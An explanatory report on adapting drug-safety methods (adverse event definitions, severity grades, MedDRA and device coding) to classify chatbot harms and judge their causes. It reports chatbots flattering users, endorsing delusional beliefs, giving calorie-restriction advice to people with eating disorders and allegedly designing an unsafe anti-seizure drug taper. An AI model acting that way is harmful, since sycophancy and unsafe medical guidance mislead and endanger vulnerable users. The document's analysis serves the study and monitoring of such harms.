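# Using medical adverse event methods to classify chatbot harms and judge their causes

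## Chatbot harms and the medical idea of an adverse event

AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are programs that converse in ordinary language on almost any subject. Relatives, clinicians and journalists have linked their use to suicides, delusions, dangerous medical advice and emotional dependence, but in most of these cases nobody has established that the chatbot caused the harm. Medicine has faced the same problem with drugs for decades. When something bad happens to a patient after they take a drug, somebody must record it, decide how severe it was and judge whether the drug caused it.

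### Harm through advice and harm through conversation

Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, died in 2026 after tapering off lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. She had averaged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT during 2025. *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot helped her cut the dose and reassured her about warning signs, and that doctors described the taper as unsafe. Her parents sued OpenAI that October, alleging that ChatGPT designed the tapering schedule (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). According to their complaint, the daily dose fell from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has yet tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

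If the parents are right, this was harm through advice, in which a user acts on what a chatbot said and the action causes harm. The same category includes a case from *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), in which chatbots gave calorie-restriction guidance to people seeking help with eating disorders.

Harm through conversation comes from the exchange itself, even when the chatbot gives the user no instructions to follow. In a lawsuit covered by CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians working in pairs found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs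 in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had apparently endorsed the belief. Four accounts described a suicide. Because the accounts were submitted voluntarily and not verified, the researchers draw no conclusions about cause. Dependence is another harm of this kind. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* cites research on users who grew as attached to AI companions as people do to one another, and who suffered when the software began to behave differently.

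The two kinds of harm need different proof. In Wan's case, an assessor has to ask whether ChatGPT's replies led her to lower the dose and whether the lower dose killed her. The second is an ordinary medical question, because doctors have long known that withdrawing an anti-seizure drug is dangerous. When a delusion grows over months of conversation, there is no intermediate step like the dose change, so the assessor has to connect the conversation directly to the illness. Some cases involve both kinds of harm. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), an openly anecdotal collection, describes a woman with severe mental illness who regarded ChatGPT as her best friend and, after talking to it, became convinced that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication.

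### From one patient to the regulator

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of medicines and any other problems medicines cause. This definition comes from the World Health Organization and is repeated in the *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules.

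Suppose a woman starts a new blood-pressure tablet on Monday and has a severe headache on Thursday. By Friday morning it has gone.

If a woman takes a tablet and then gets a headache, the headache is an adverse event. ICH's *Post-Approval Safety Data* (2025) applies that term to any untoward medical occurrence in a patient exposed to a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. To count as an adverse reaction, the headache must also have at least a reasonable possibility of being caused by the tablet. If she has had a migraine every month for twenty years and this one came on schedule, it is probably an event but not a reaction. A reaction seems quite likely if she never gets headaches and the tablet works by widening blood vessels.

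Britain's Yellow Card scheme accepts reports from patients and carers as well as health professionals (Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues, *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, 2024). An unsolicited report is called a spontaneous report. Before it can go to a regulator, ICH requires it to include an event, a suspect product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. "Identifiable" means only that a real person exists, though a username on a website is not enough to show that. Regulators then treat the event as a suspected reaction even if the reporter expressed no view about the cause. The "adverse reactions" in a regulator's database are therefore only suspected, which newspaper accounts of such databases often miss.

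A coder then matches the woman's own words to a standard term in a medical dictionary, so that a search for "headache" finds her report along with other reports of headaches. Her original wording stays on file.

Someone then has to decide whether the event was serious. Severity describes an event's intensity as mild, moderate or severe, while seriousness depends on its outcome. ICH's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) gives a severe headache as an example of an event that is intense but medically minor. An event is serious if it involves death, immediate danger of death, admission to hospital or a longer stay there, lasting disability, or a birth defect. Doctors may also judge other important medical events to be serious, and ICH's examples include the development of drug dependency. The woman's headache meets none of these criteria, but a mild heart attack that put her in hospital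 overnight would be serious.

A reaction is "expected" if the product's official labelling already describes it in the same form and to the same degree. A listed reaction that kills the patient still counts as unexpected unless the labelling lists it as potentially fatal. Under ICH's rules, a company has 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. The headache is non-serious, so that deadline would not normally apply to it.

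Causality assessment means judging how likely it is that the tablet caused this woman's headache. Reviewers look at the timing, her other illnesses and medicines, and whether the evidence supports the diagnosis. They also check what happened when she stopped the tablets (dechallenge) and, if she tried them again, whether the headache came back (rechallenge). In clinical trials and device studies, the result is usually called relatedness. According to *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Ohta, Ota and Ohta, 2026), clinicians, regulators and companies all make these assessments, most often by clinical judgement alone or with a standard scale. In 1995 ICH found no agreed international wording for the result, with "probably", "possibly" and "likely related" all in use.

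A single report of a headache seldom shows whether this tablet caused it. Several hundred reports of severe headache, when similar drugs have a few dozen, might amount to a signal, which is information that suggests a new possible link between a product and an event and is strong enough to justify checking. In the EU, officials first validate a signal by checking whether the reports hold enough evidence to take further, then confirm, prioritise and assess it. EMA's *Signal management* warns that a signal does not mean the medicine caused the event, since an illness or another medicine may explain it. After the assessment, an expert committee can recommend doing nothing, gathering more data, changing the label or imposing urgent restrictions.

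The number of reports can also rise when the harm has not become more common. ICH calls this stimulated reporting when it follows press coverage or litigation, and EMA also lists invitations from patients' organisations as a trigger. Accounts of chatbot harm have accumulated under all of these conditions. The Human Line Project invited people to send in their accounts, newspapers have covered the deaths at length, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI in one October press release. Stimulated reports are still worth having, and pharmacovigilance counts them as spontaneous reports, but they are useless for working out how common a harm is.

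### Why a drug is an easier suspect than a chatbot

ICH's list of details for an urgent report includes the batch number, the strength, the daily dose, the reason for prescribing, and the dates the patient started and stopped taking the drug. A pharmacist could get most of these from the box and the prescription, but someone reporting harm from a chatbot would find nearly all of them hard to supply.

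A tablet's batch number can be traced to tablets with the same active substance at the same strength, but a company can change the model behind a chatbot and keep the name. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had made it excessively sycophantic, or too ready to agree with and flatter the user. In the same month ChatGPT gained a memory that carried over from one chat to the next. Morrin and colleagues observe that the harms in their accounts began mostly in the second and third quarters of that year. They add that growing use might explain this just as well, and only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a date. If a report names only "ChatGPT", readers can't tell which version the person used. A chatbot's replies also depend on what the user types, so two people using the same version on the same evening can have very different exposures, which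 they have partly shaped themselves.

Dose is no easier to measure. Wan's 1,500 messages a week, more than 200 a day, were heavy use, but the more relevant measure may be the hours spent, the length of a single unbroken conversation, or the proportion of replies that endorsed something false. Chatbot users also set their own dose, whereas a prescriber usually sets the dose of a medicine. A person who is becoming manic and has stopped sleeping may well write more because of the illness, so heavy use in the weeks before a breakdown could be a cause of it, an early symptom, or quite possibly both.

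Pharmacologists know enough about what many drugs do in the body to say which harms are plausible. For delusions linked to chatbots, the obvious candidate mechanism is validation, in which the chatbot endorses beliefs that a friend might have questioned. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the accounts so far give it little support. Morrin and colleagues' raters found clear validation in only about half of the delusional cases, and the paired raters agreed on this item in 73.5% of accounts before a third rater settled their disagreements. Brief accounts written from memory may leave validation out. The case for causation is easier to make when harm comes from a chatbot's advice, because the damage often has a known mechanism, as when someone with epilepsy stops taking an anti-seizure drug.

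An assessor also uses the indication, the illness for which a doctor prescribes a drug, to judge what might have happened to the patient without the drug. People use chatbots for many reasons. In Morrin and colleagues' accounts, the leading ones were companionship (20.0%), creativity or leisure (19.5%) and emotional support (18.4%). Social isolation was a common outcome, appearing in 56.8% of accounts. People who are already isolated have more reason to look for company in a chatbot, so much of that isolation may have preceded their chatbot use.

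A chatbot conversation usually leaves a written record, whereas taking a tablet does not. The transcript can show what the chatbot said and when, but an assessor still has to infer how it affected the reader. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) urges AI companies to share anonymised adverse event data with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which no harm followed.

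### A product with no declared medical purpose

Medical device law covers products that their makers intend for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Taher and colleagues explain that it excludes products for general wellbeing. Companies that sell general-purpose chatbots usually declare no medical purpose for them, so the law usually does not cover these products.

By May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that people use chatbots as health tools anyway, partly because healthcare organisations have been cautious about adopting AI of their own.

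*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting the Yellow Card scheme to mental health harms linked to AI, with a formal reporting channel equivalent to the one for drug reactions. The Psychiatric Times article goes further and uses the whole process of drug regulation as its template, from trials before release to monitoring afterwards. The UK regulator already uses procedures developed for pharmaceuticals to judge mental health apps that count as medical devices. Taher and colleagues warn that using the procedures this way can miss important harms and give too much weight to lesser ones, even though those apps have a stated purpose and a defined group of patients, which general-purpose chatbots lack. The remaining question is which steps from event to regulatory action regulators and researchers can keep as they are, which they would need to change, and which have no counterpart when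 the suspected cause is a conversation.

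## Grading how bad a harm was

Medicine uses severity and seriousness to decide how much attention a report of harm deserves. Both measures work well enough for a rash or a failing liver, but they give some odd results for the mental states that people blame on chatbots.

### The medical scales

Doctors who run cancer trials grade severity with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). The system began in 1982 and is now at version 6.0, according to the National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting*. The institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) describes up to five grades for each of hundreds of events. The descriptions differ by event, but all follow a general guideline, which the table shows beside three of the psychiatric entries.

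| Grade | General guideline | Insomnia | Delusions | Suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild; few or no symptoms and no treatment needed | Mild difficulty sleeping | No such grade | No such grade |
| 2 | Moderate; minor treatment needed, or trouble with tasks such as shopping and managing money | Moderate difficulty | Moderate symptoms | No such grade |
| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening; hospital care needed, or trouble with washing, dressing or eating | Severe difficulty | Severe symptoms, outpatient care, or new onset | Attempt without intent to die |
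| 4 | Life-threatening, or urgent treatment needed | No such grade | Danger to life, threats of harm, or hospital care needed | Attempt with intent to die that requires hospital care |
| 5 | Death | No such grade | Death | Death |

An event earns a grade if it meets any one of the conditions in the box.

The list of outcomes that make an event serious, such as death, a hospital stay or lasting disability, comes from ICH guideline E2A, which is still in force according to EMA's *ICH E2A Clinical safety data management*. The full text, FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guideline on Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), counts an event as "life-threatening" only if the patient was at risk of death at the time. An event that could have killed only if it had been more severe does not qualify. "Important medical events" need only put the patient in jeopardy or call for treatment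 to prevent one of the listed outcomes. Convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay are an example.

Both measures apply to something that has happened to a person, unlike the ratings of potential harm that researchers give chatbot answers in tests.

### Lost sleep, a delusion and a suicide attempt

Suppose a student talks to a companion chatbot until four in the morning every night for a week. CTCAE defines insomnia as difficulty falling or staying asleep, so the entry does not strictly fit her, because she never tried to sleep. A grader who uses it anyway has only the words "mild", "moderate" and "severe" to go on, with no count of hours or nights, so one grader could easily choose grade 2 and another grade 3. The general guideline helps a little. If she has stopped shopping or paying bills, that suggests grade 2, and if she has stopped washing, grade 3. But a psychiatrist might see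 the same week as early mania, which is more worrying but could get a lower grade, because CTCAE lists a decreased need for sleep among the mild manic symptoms, at grade 1.

Under E2A the student's lost sleep is non-serious, which is right for most people. For someone with bipolar disorder, a week of very short nights can be the start of a manic episode, and a doctor could reasonably call it an important medical event. But the doctor would need to know about the disorder, and a flatmate's report may not mention it.

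Suppose a man becomes convinced, over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, that he has discovered a new law of physics. He is calm, agrees to go into hospital and stays two nights. CTCAE grades his delusions as 4, because hospital care is one of its grade 4 conditions for delusions. A man whose delusions have led him to threaten his neighbours gets the same grade. If a crisis team had looked after the first man at home, his delusions would have been grade 3. CTCAE's general guideline and its entries for anxiety and delirium put hospital care at grade 3.

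Another problem is that the "new onset" condition makes any first delusion grade 3, even a moderate one, while a moderate delusion in someone who has had delusions before can stay at grade 2. If researchers used CTCAE to compare chatbot users with and without a psychiatric history, those without one would seem more severely harmed, partly because of this wording.

Under E2A, the physicist's delusion counts as serious because he was admitted to hospital. If the crisis team had treated him at home, it would have counted only if a doctor judged it medically important. Whether a deluded person is admitted depends on free beds, insurance, the local law on compulsory treatment and how much his family can cope with. Both texts refer to needing hospital care, so a man who needed a bed and could not get one should arguably qualify under either. In practice, a relative's report is more likely to record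 whether he was admitted than what a psychiatrist would have advised.

CTCAE's entry for suicide attempts gives the worst result. Suppose a woman tries to kill herself, intending to die, but a friend finds her in time and the emergency department sends her home the same night. Grade 3 covers attempts without intent to die, and grade 4 covers attempts with intent that require hospitalization, so her attempt fits neither. The grade 3 wording also contradicts CTCAE's own definition of a suicide attempt, which is self-harm meant to end one's life. A grader could fall back on the general guideline and give her grade 3 for a medically significant event. Her attempt would then be graded lower than a suicide plan with serious intent that required hospitalization, which gets grade 4 under the separate entry for suicidal thoughts.

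E2A does not do much better. She survived, has no disability and did not stay in hospital. If her life was never actually in danger that night, the attempt was not life-threatening in the guideline's sense, and it counts as serious only under the clause on important medical events. Most doctors would surely apply that clause, but whether a suicide attempt counts as serious shouldn't depend on an assessor's discretion, least of all if the assessor works for a chatbot company and has no medical training.

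### What a panel of experts would change

Designers of mental health apps faced these problems before chatbot makers did. Taher and colleagues asked specialists how Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) should adapt its drug-based methods to these apps. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see the group's answers and can then revise their own.

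The researchers invited 36 professionals, and 20 took part, 17 of them based in the UK. In the first round, the panel answered 11 questions, mostly in their own words. Two researchers independently turned the answers into statements, then agreed on a list of 64. In the second round, the panellists rated each statement on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. In the third round, they saw their own ratings beside the group's and could change them. Consensus required at least 80% of the panel to agree with a statement, and 41 of the 64 statements reached it.

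Only 18 people finished the third round, so each vote changed a percentage by about 6 points. A statement needed 15 votes to pass. Those that passed at 83% had exactly 15 and would have failed with one fewer.

Seventeen of the 18 (94%) said that the current definition of a serious adverse event is unfit for mental health interventions. Fifteen found birth defects implausible as a result of using an app. Everyone agreed that "serious" should take in serious effects on mood, behaviour, wellbeing and functioning as well as physical harm. The panel also named events that should count even if the person never goes into hospital:

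- suicide attempts (94%)
- an increase in intentional self-harm (100%)
- an increase in harm to others (100%)
- seizures set off by on-screen flashes (100%)
- any harm that lasts longer than six months (89%)

These additions would settle the case of the woman the emergency department sent home. They would change little for the student, and the physicist's delusion already counted as serious because he was hospitalized. Delusions are not on the list, although they are among the harms people most often link to chatbots. A delusion treated at home would count as serious only if it lasted more than six months or an assessor relied on the general principle about mood and functioning.

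The six-month rule has no minimum severity, so seven months of slightly poor sleep would be as serious as a suicide attempt. It also can't help with quick decisions, because nobody knows by ICH's 15-day reporting deadline whether a harm will last six months. A reporting system could still use the rule to upgrade a case later, if someone follows up.

The panel reached no consensus on whether events that a good treatment might also provoke should count as serious. Eleven of the 18 members (61%) disagreed that triggering a trauma-related flashback should count, and half disagreed that panic attacks should. Consensus against counting an event required 80% to disagree.

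In a 2021 consultation on medical device rules with 891 respondents, professionals asked the MHRA to include mental health effects among serious events. The government replied that it did not yet have suitable mechanisms to regulate these effects. Taher and colleagues therefore recommend more consultation on how to widen the definition, and do not offer a finished replacement.

Their panel also looked at Britain's Yellow Card scheme. Fifteen of the 18 panellists had not known that it accepts reports about digital mental health products, so few ordinary users are likely to know. The scheme files every psychological reaction under "psychiatric disorders". Of the panel, 89% thought this loses useful detail and 94% thought it may put people off reporting milder problems. The panel preferred the heading "mental health adverse reactions", with four subtypes: intentional self-harm, threat to others,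 suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and new mental health symptoms. They also wanted each report to include the reaction's severity or impact, its duration, a free-text description and whether the person gave up the therapy because of it.

Those fields would suit chatbots fairly well, although delusions would fall under the same "new symptoms" heading as everything from low mood to hallucinations. The panel also recognised that a voluntary scheme misses people who are unwilling or unable to report. Someone with a delusion, for example, may well think that the chatbot has helped him. The panel proposed that the product itself regularly ask users about their symptoms (94%). Patients may also be better than doctors at reporting such symptoms. An earlier review of Yellow Card data, which Taher and colleagues cite, found that patients were more likely than health professionals to report psychiatric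 reactions.

The panel included no patients or carers, a serious gap because it was deciding which harms count as serious. About two-thirds of the members worked in higher education, and most of the people who were invited but did not take part were not academics. Some panellists worked for companies in the field, such as Big Health and SilverCloud. Such companies might prefer a narrow definition, but the panel voted for a wider one, so commercial interest does not seem to have decided the result. The main limit for chatbots is that the study excluded wellness products for the general public. The proposals on self-harm and suicide attempts are still easy to apply, since a suicide attempt is just as grave when the product is not a medical device, but the panel's views on distress are harder to apply.

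### Distress that belongs to the treatment

A therapist treating a fear of dogs will eventually bring in a dog, and the treatment works by provoking the patient's fear. Sixteen of the 18 panellists agreed that short-term distress from frightening situations or painful memories is part of therapy and should not count as an adverse event. But 15 said that therapists should monitor such worsening, and 16 wanted long follow-up to separate passing distress from lasting harm. Distress can still become an adverse reaction, for example if it makes the patient quit therapy. Researchers disagree about whether getting worse is a necessary stage of treatment or an unwanted effect of it. Taher and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 3–10% of psychotherapy patients deteriorated.

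A woman might talk to a companion chatbot about her brother's death every night for a month and cry each time. She may be grieving in a way that will help her, or she may be getting worse. A therapist with a treatment plan could have said beforehand roughly how long the distress should last and what would be a bad sign. With the companion app, there is no diagnosis or expected course of recovery, and nobody is checking on her. The allowance for short-term distress depends on all three, so it should not extend to an app that has none of them.

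Distress over a chatbot can be recorded as an adverse event even when it is ordinary sadness. The term implies no blame, grade 1 covers mild symptoms that need no treatment, and recording an event doesn't oblige anyone to report it urgently to a regulator. This could fill the databases with minor cases, but excluding the woman's distress at the outset would be worse, because nobody could then look back and see that it had lasted a year. An in-between case is a therapist telling a patient to practise difficult conversations with a chatbot between sessions. Those exercises are part of a plan, so the allowance can reasonably cover them.

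Looking for distress can also miss harm altogether. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask a chatbot forty times in an evening whether he could have left the gas on, and feel better after each answer. Clinicians who treat the disorder generally think this sort of reassurance keeps it going, but if he reported on the chatbot at all, he would probably praise it.

Sixteen panellists thought it very important to separate products that people use alone from those used with a clinician's guidance. Adverse events are easier to miss when no human is in contact with the user. Taher and colleagues therefore suggest that self-guided products measure symptoms before and after use or, with the user's consent, automatically alert clinicians when the user gets worse. A chatbot company could easily build a symptom questionnaire, but it usually has no clinical team to receive the alerts.

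### Severity scales for AI incidents

People who record AI incidents have to cover far more than health, including lost money, leaked data and damaged infrastructure, and one incident can involve thousands of people. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has proposed a template for mandatory incident reports that includes the nature and severity of the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares it with templates from the European Commission and the OECD. All three try to quantify severity, but CSET's also covers frequency, remediability and optionality, which mean roughly how often the harm occurs, whether anyone can put it right and whether the people affected could have opted out.

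Recording remediability would improve the grading of chatbot harms, because CTCAE's entries for delusions and insomnia don't cover recovery. Optionality is harder to apply, because a person who has become dependent on a companion chatbot may not feel free to stop, even though nobody has to use one. Sidhu and colleagues note that reporters may find remediability hard to judge when they first file, and suggest making such fields optional or asking again later.

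CSET's AI Harm Framework, published in 2023, left severity to future versions. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) filled this gap with a numerical severity scale covering ten categories of harm, drawn from CSET's work. It also introduced a tool that applies the scale to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm linked to AI. A language model first summarises each incident and lists the harms. It then rates their severity in a separate step, using only the structured list, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors.

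MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a scale based on CSET's and Mylius's work to ask experts how much harm 24 AI risks might cause by 2030. Two of the scale's ten columns are most relevant to chatbot cases.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | None, or under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
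| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A suicide is grade 5 in CTCAE, the highest grade, but only level 3 on this scale, the same as an accident that kills 99 people. A suicide attempt that leaves severe injuries counts as "minor". The scale has no column for delusions, so if the physicist was physically unhurt, his time in hospital would be rated negligible. This is a reasonable way to rank threats to whole societies, which was the survey's purpose, but it is useless for deciding which chatbot user's case to look at first.

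The level also depends on how a database groups cases. A hundred suicides linked to one chatbot would be a hundred level 3 incidents if the database recorded them separately, but one level 4 incident if it recorded them together. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether harm to many people from one model is one incident or many. A clinical scale avoids this problem because it always grades harm to one patient.

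The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now rates harm in 13 categories. It added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation to the original ten, so a delusion can be rated. But its "negligible" level also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. A negligible rating for psychological harm may therefore mean only that a journalist did not ask about it, whereas a grade 1 event in CTCAE is a mild event that did happen.

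It is also unclear how far to trust the ratings. In April 2025 Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents might have a rating one or two points away from a human's, a large difference on a five-point scale. Disagreements were more common in categories that depend on wording than in numerical ones. Psychological harm was not yet a category, but it also depends on wording. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that its tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the supporting article is still forthcoming. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which describes the same tracker and its 1,600 incidents, says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. Until someone does, the ratings are adequate for sorting large numbers of reports but not reliable enough to judge a single case.

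The AI scales have a category for financial loss. E2A lists no financial outcome, and CTCAE's psychiatric entries mention money only as a sign of illness: trouble managing it can make a symptom grade 2, and "financial indiscretions" are an example of severe mania. A man who spends his $9,000 savings on an invention that a chatbot praised would get no grade on either scale for the loss itself. On the MIT FutureTech scale he gets level 1, the same as someone who lost nothing, though the money may have been his rent for the year. Mylius warns that levels in different categories are not equivalent, so a level 2 financial loss is not necessarily as bad as a level 2 injury. For a single user, it would be more useful to record the amount lost, what share of his savings it was and whether he can get any of it back.

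## Coding what happened: medical dictionaries and AI harm taxonomies

A regulator can see from a grade how bad one person's harm was, but not whether other people have suffered the same thing. That requires counting reports, and a database can count them together only if they carry the same term. Suppose three families write in about a chatbot. One says a son "thinks God picked him", another that a wife "lost touch with reality", and the third that a brother "was flying and had a plan to save the world". If a coder gives these reports three unrelated terms instead of the same standard one, the regulator sees three isolated reports rather than three reports of one problem, and probably nobody looks further.

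### MedDRA's five levels

Drug regulators and companies code events with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which ICH developed and first released in 1999. Australia's medicines regulator assigns MedDRA terms before a report enters its database, according to TGA's *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)*. The dictionary has five levels, and a delusion passes through them like this:

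| Level | Term for a delusion |
|---|---|
| System organ class | Psychiatric disorders |
| High level group term | Disturbances in thinking and perception |
| High level term | Delusional symptoms |
| Preferred term | Delusion |
| Lowest level term | Delusions |

The coder starts at the bottom of the MedDRA hierarchy, with the lowest level term closest to the reporter's words. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) defines a preferred term as a single medical concept, and a lowest level term as a synonym or variant of one preferred term. For example, "queasy" leads to the preferred term "Nausea" (Oracle, *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*). The dictionary fixes the links above the preferred term, so the coder does not have to decide where nausea belongs. The top level has 27 system organ classes (Qureshi, 2016).

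Analysts often count at the level of preferred terms, which are very specific. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) used 55,177 reports to the US drug regulator, which contained 9,168 different preferred terms under 337 high level group terms. With that many preferred terms to choose from, coders can easily record the same rare problem under several different ones.

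Reports of similar chatbot harms are likely to end up under different MedDRA terms. A coder could reasonably file the three families' reports under "Delusion", "Psychotic disorder" and "Mania". These preferred terms belong to different high level groups, so the only category containing all three is "Psychiatric disorders", which also contains every report of low mood and lost sleep. Regulators address this with Standardised MedDRA Queries, ready-made lists of related terms to search for together, including one for psychosis. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) calls such grouping critical for signal detection, and describes software that proposes the list by finding the terms closest in meaning to a query. Grouping still takes judgement. CIOMS (2025), an international council of medical science bodies, found that companies had no guidance on how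 to group nearly synonymous terms on drug labels when neither the hierarchy nor the standard queries were suitable. To search for chatbot harms, somebody would have to write a list that includes terms for delusions, mania, self-harm and dependence.

MedDRA has no branch for harm linked to AI. Version 29.0 came out on 1 March 2026, and RegIntelHub, a regulatory newsletter, reports that 1,042 of 1,380 change requests were approved. These added one high level term but no system organ class, high level group term or standard query. The newsletter mentions no chatbot term at lower levels, but it gives only totals, so a new preferred or lowest level term for chatbots could exist in that version or in the smaller update that follows each September.

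The gap matters less than it might seem, because MedDRA describes what happened to the patient. Sharma lists severity, frequency and the names of drugs and devices as outside MedDRA's scope. A coder would record "Severe delusions after talking to ChatGPT every night" as "Delusion" and put the severity and the suspected product in other fields of the report. For a medicine, coders can fill the product field from a drug dictionary, but regulators share no standard list of chatbots and their versions. MedDRA's own terms are probably inadequate for emotional dependence, however. A coder with a report about a companion app would have to use a general term for dependence, which is grouped with the terms for substance addiction.

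The choice of term can also affect the later judgement about cause. Lopez and colleagues used software agents to help score a causality scale that includes a point for objective evidence of the event. For that item, one agent sorted event terms into observable signs and subjective symptoms, under a rule that classed every psychiatric disorder as a symptom. A delusion therefore gets no point for objective evidence, even if two psychiatrists examined the patient and a transcript shows the belief forming.

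### Device codes and the product's behaviour

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators agree on common rules for devices, maintains a different set of codes. In *Considerations for the selection of IMDRF Adverse Event Terminology*, IMDRF (2026) explains seven groups of codes and expects every report to include at least one from each. In one worked example, AI software that reads chest X-rays missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who then needed intensive care. The manufacturer found that the software's training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses.

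| Group | What it records | Codes in the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| A | The problem with the device | False negative result |
| G | The part involved | Computer software |
| E | The patient's signs, symptoms or conditions | Pneumonia |
| F | The consequences for the patient | Misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and treatment, disease progression, worsening of an existing condition |
| B | How the manufacturer investigated | Review of event logs, analysis of information from the hospital |
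| C | What the investigation found | AI training or validation problem |
| D | The root cause | AI training or validation process |

A report in this form separates what someone says the product did from what an investigator found. In another of IMDRF's examples, a woman says that her powered wheelchair rolled into a busy junction on its own. The coder records "unintended movement" as the device problem. A technician then inspects the chair and finds nothing to explain the movement, so the conclusion is "cause not established", but her account stays in the record.

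Chatbot reports badly need that separation. A chatbot can say almost anything, so the most useful evidence in a report is what it said. A mother could allege that the chatbot encouraged her son to hide his plans, the company could review the logs, and the record would hold both her allegation and the company's findings. Device codes also suit harm caused by advice. According to Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events*, the UK regulator regards indirect harm as the most likely outcome when medical software goes wrong, and IMDRF has codes for delayed diagnosis or treatment.

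A relative who knows very little can still file a complete report, because each of the seven groups has a code for missing information. IMDRF notes that a manufacturer could submit a fully coded report knowing only the device's name. These codes make it clear that the reporter did not overlook a field, but they could also produce a database of chatbot reports in which every field is filled and most entries mean "unknown".

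Device problem codes are hard to apply to chatbots because it can be unclear whether a behavior is a fault. IMDRF tells coders not to record normal function as a problem, such as an infusion pump's alarm sounding because the tank is empty. A chatbot that praises a bad idea may also be working as its maker intended, since the maker trained it to be pleasant. OpenAI's admission that one GPT-4o update was too sycophantic would justify a problem code for that version, but no such admission exists for most versions. Coders of ordinary devices can consult the device's intended purpose. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* contrasts the stable, fairly narrow purpose of traditional devices with the difficulties that AI medical devices raise, and general-purpose chatbots are a harder case still.

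The vocabulary is also limited. The release notes from IMDRF (2026) list 28 new terms for signs and symptoms, only one of them in the mental health group, and no new terms for device problems. IMDRF appears to number its terms in order. If so, the mental health group has about ten second-level terms, compared with more than forty for the nervous system. The nearest problem code for a chatbot reply that endorses a delusion is probably "incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result or readings", which would also cover a faulty glucose meter. Companies may add more specific terms beneath the official ones, and anyone who repeatedly has to choose "code not available" can request a new term. The deadline for the next annual cycle passed on 1 September 2026.

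IMDRF's most damaging rule for coding chatbot harms is that coders should not select a health effect for any harm they cannot confirm is related to the device, apart from a special code for unrelated deaths. MedDRA coders have no such rule. IMDRF's rule causes little trouble in the wheelchair case, because the woman plainly fell out of the chair, whatever made it move. But with a delusion, the connection to the product is itself in dispute, so applying the rule strictly would remove the illness from most reports of harm through conversation.

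Device coding is still the better model for a chatbot report, if it drops this rule and borrows its health terms from MedDRA. IMDRF's symptom terms already largely match a subset of MedDRA's, and IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) announced a mapping of the two broader levels of device-problem codes to MedDRA. The report would also need a field for the model version, which none of the seven groups of codes covers. In the X-ray example, the fault appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions.

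### Digital adverse events

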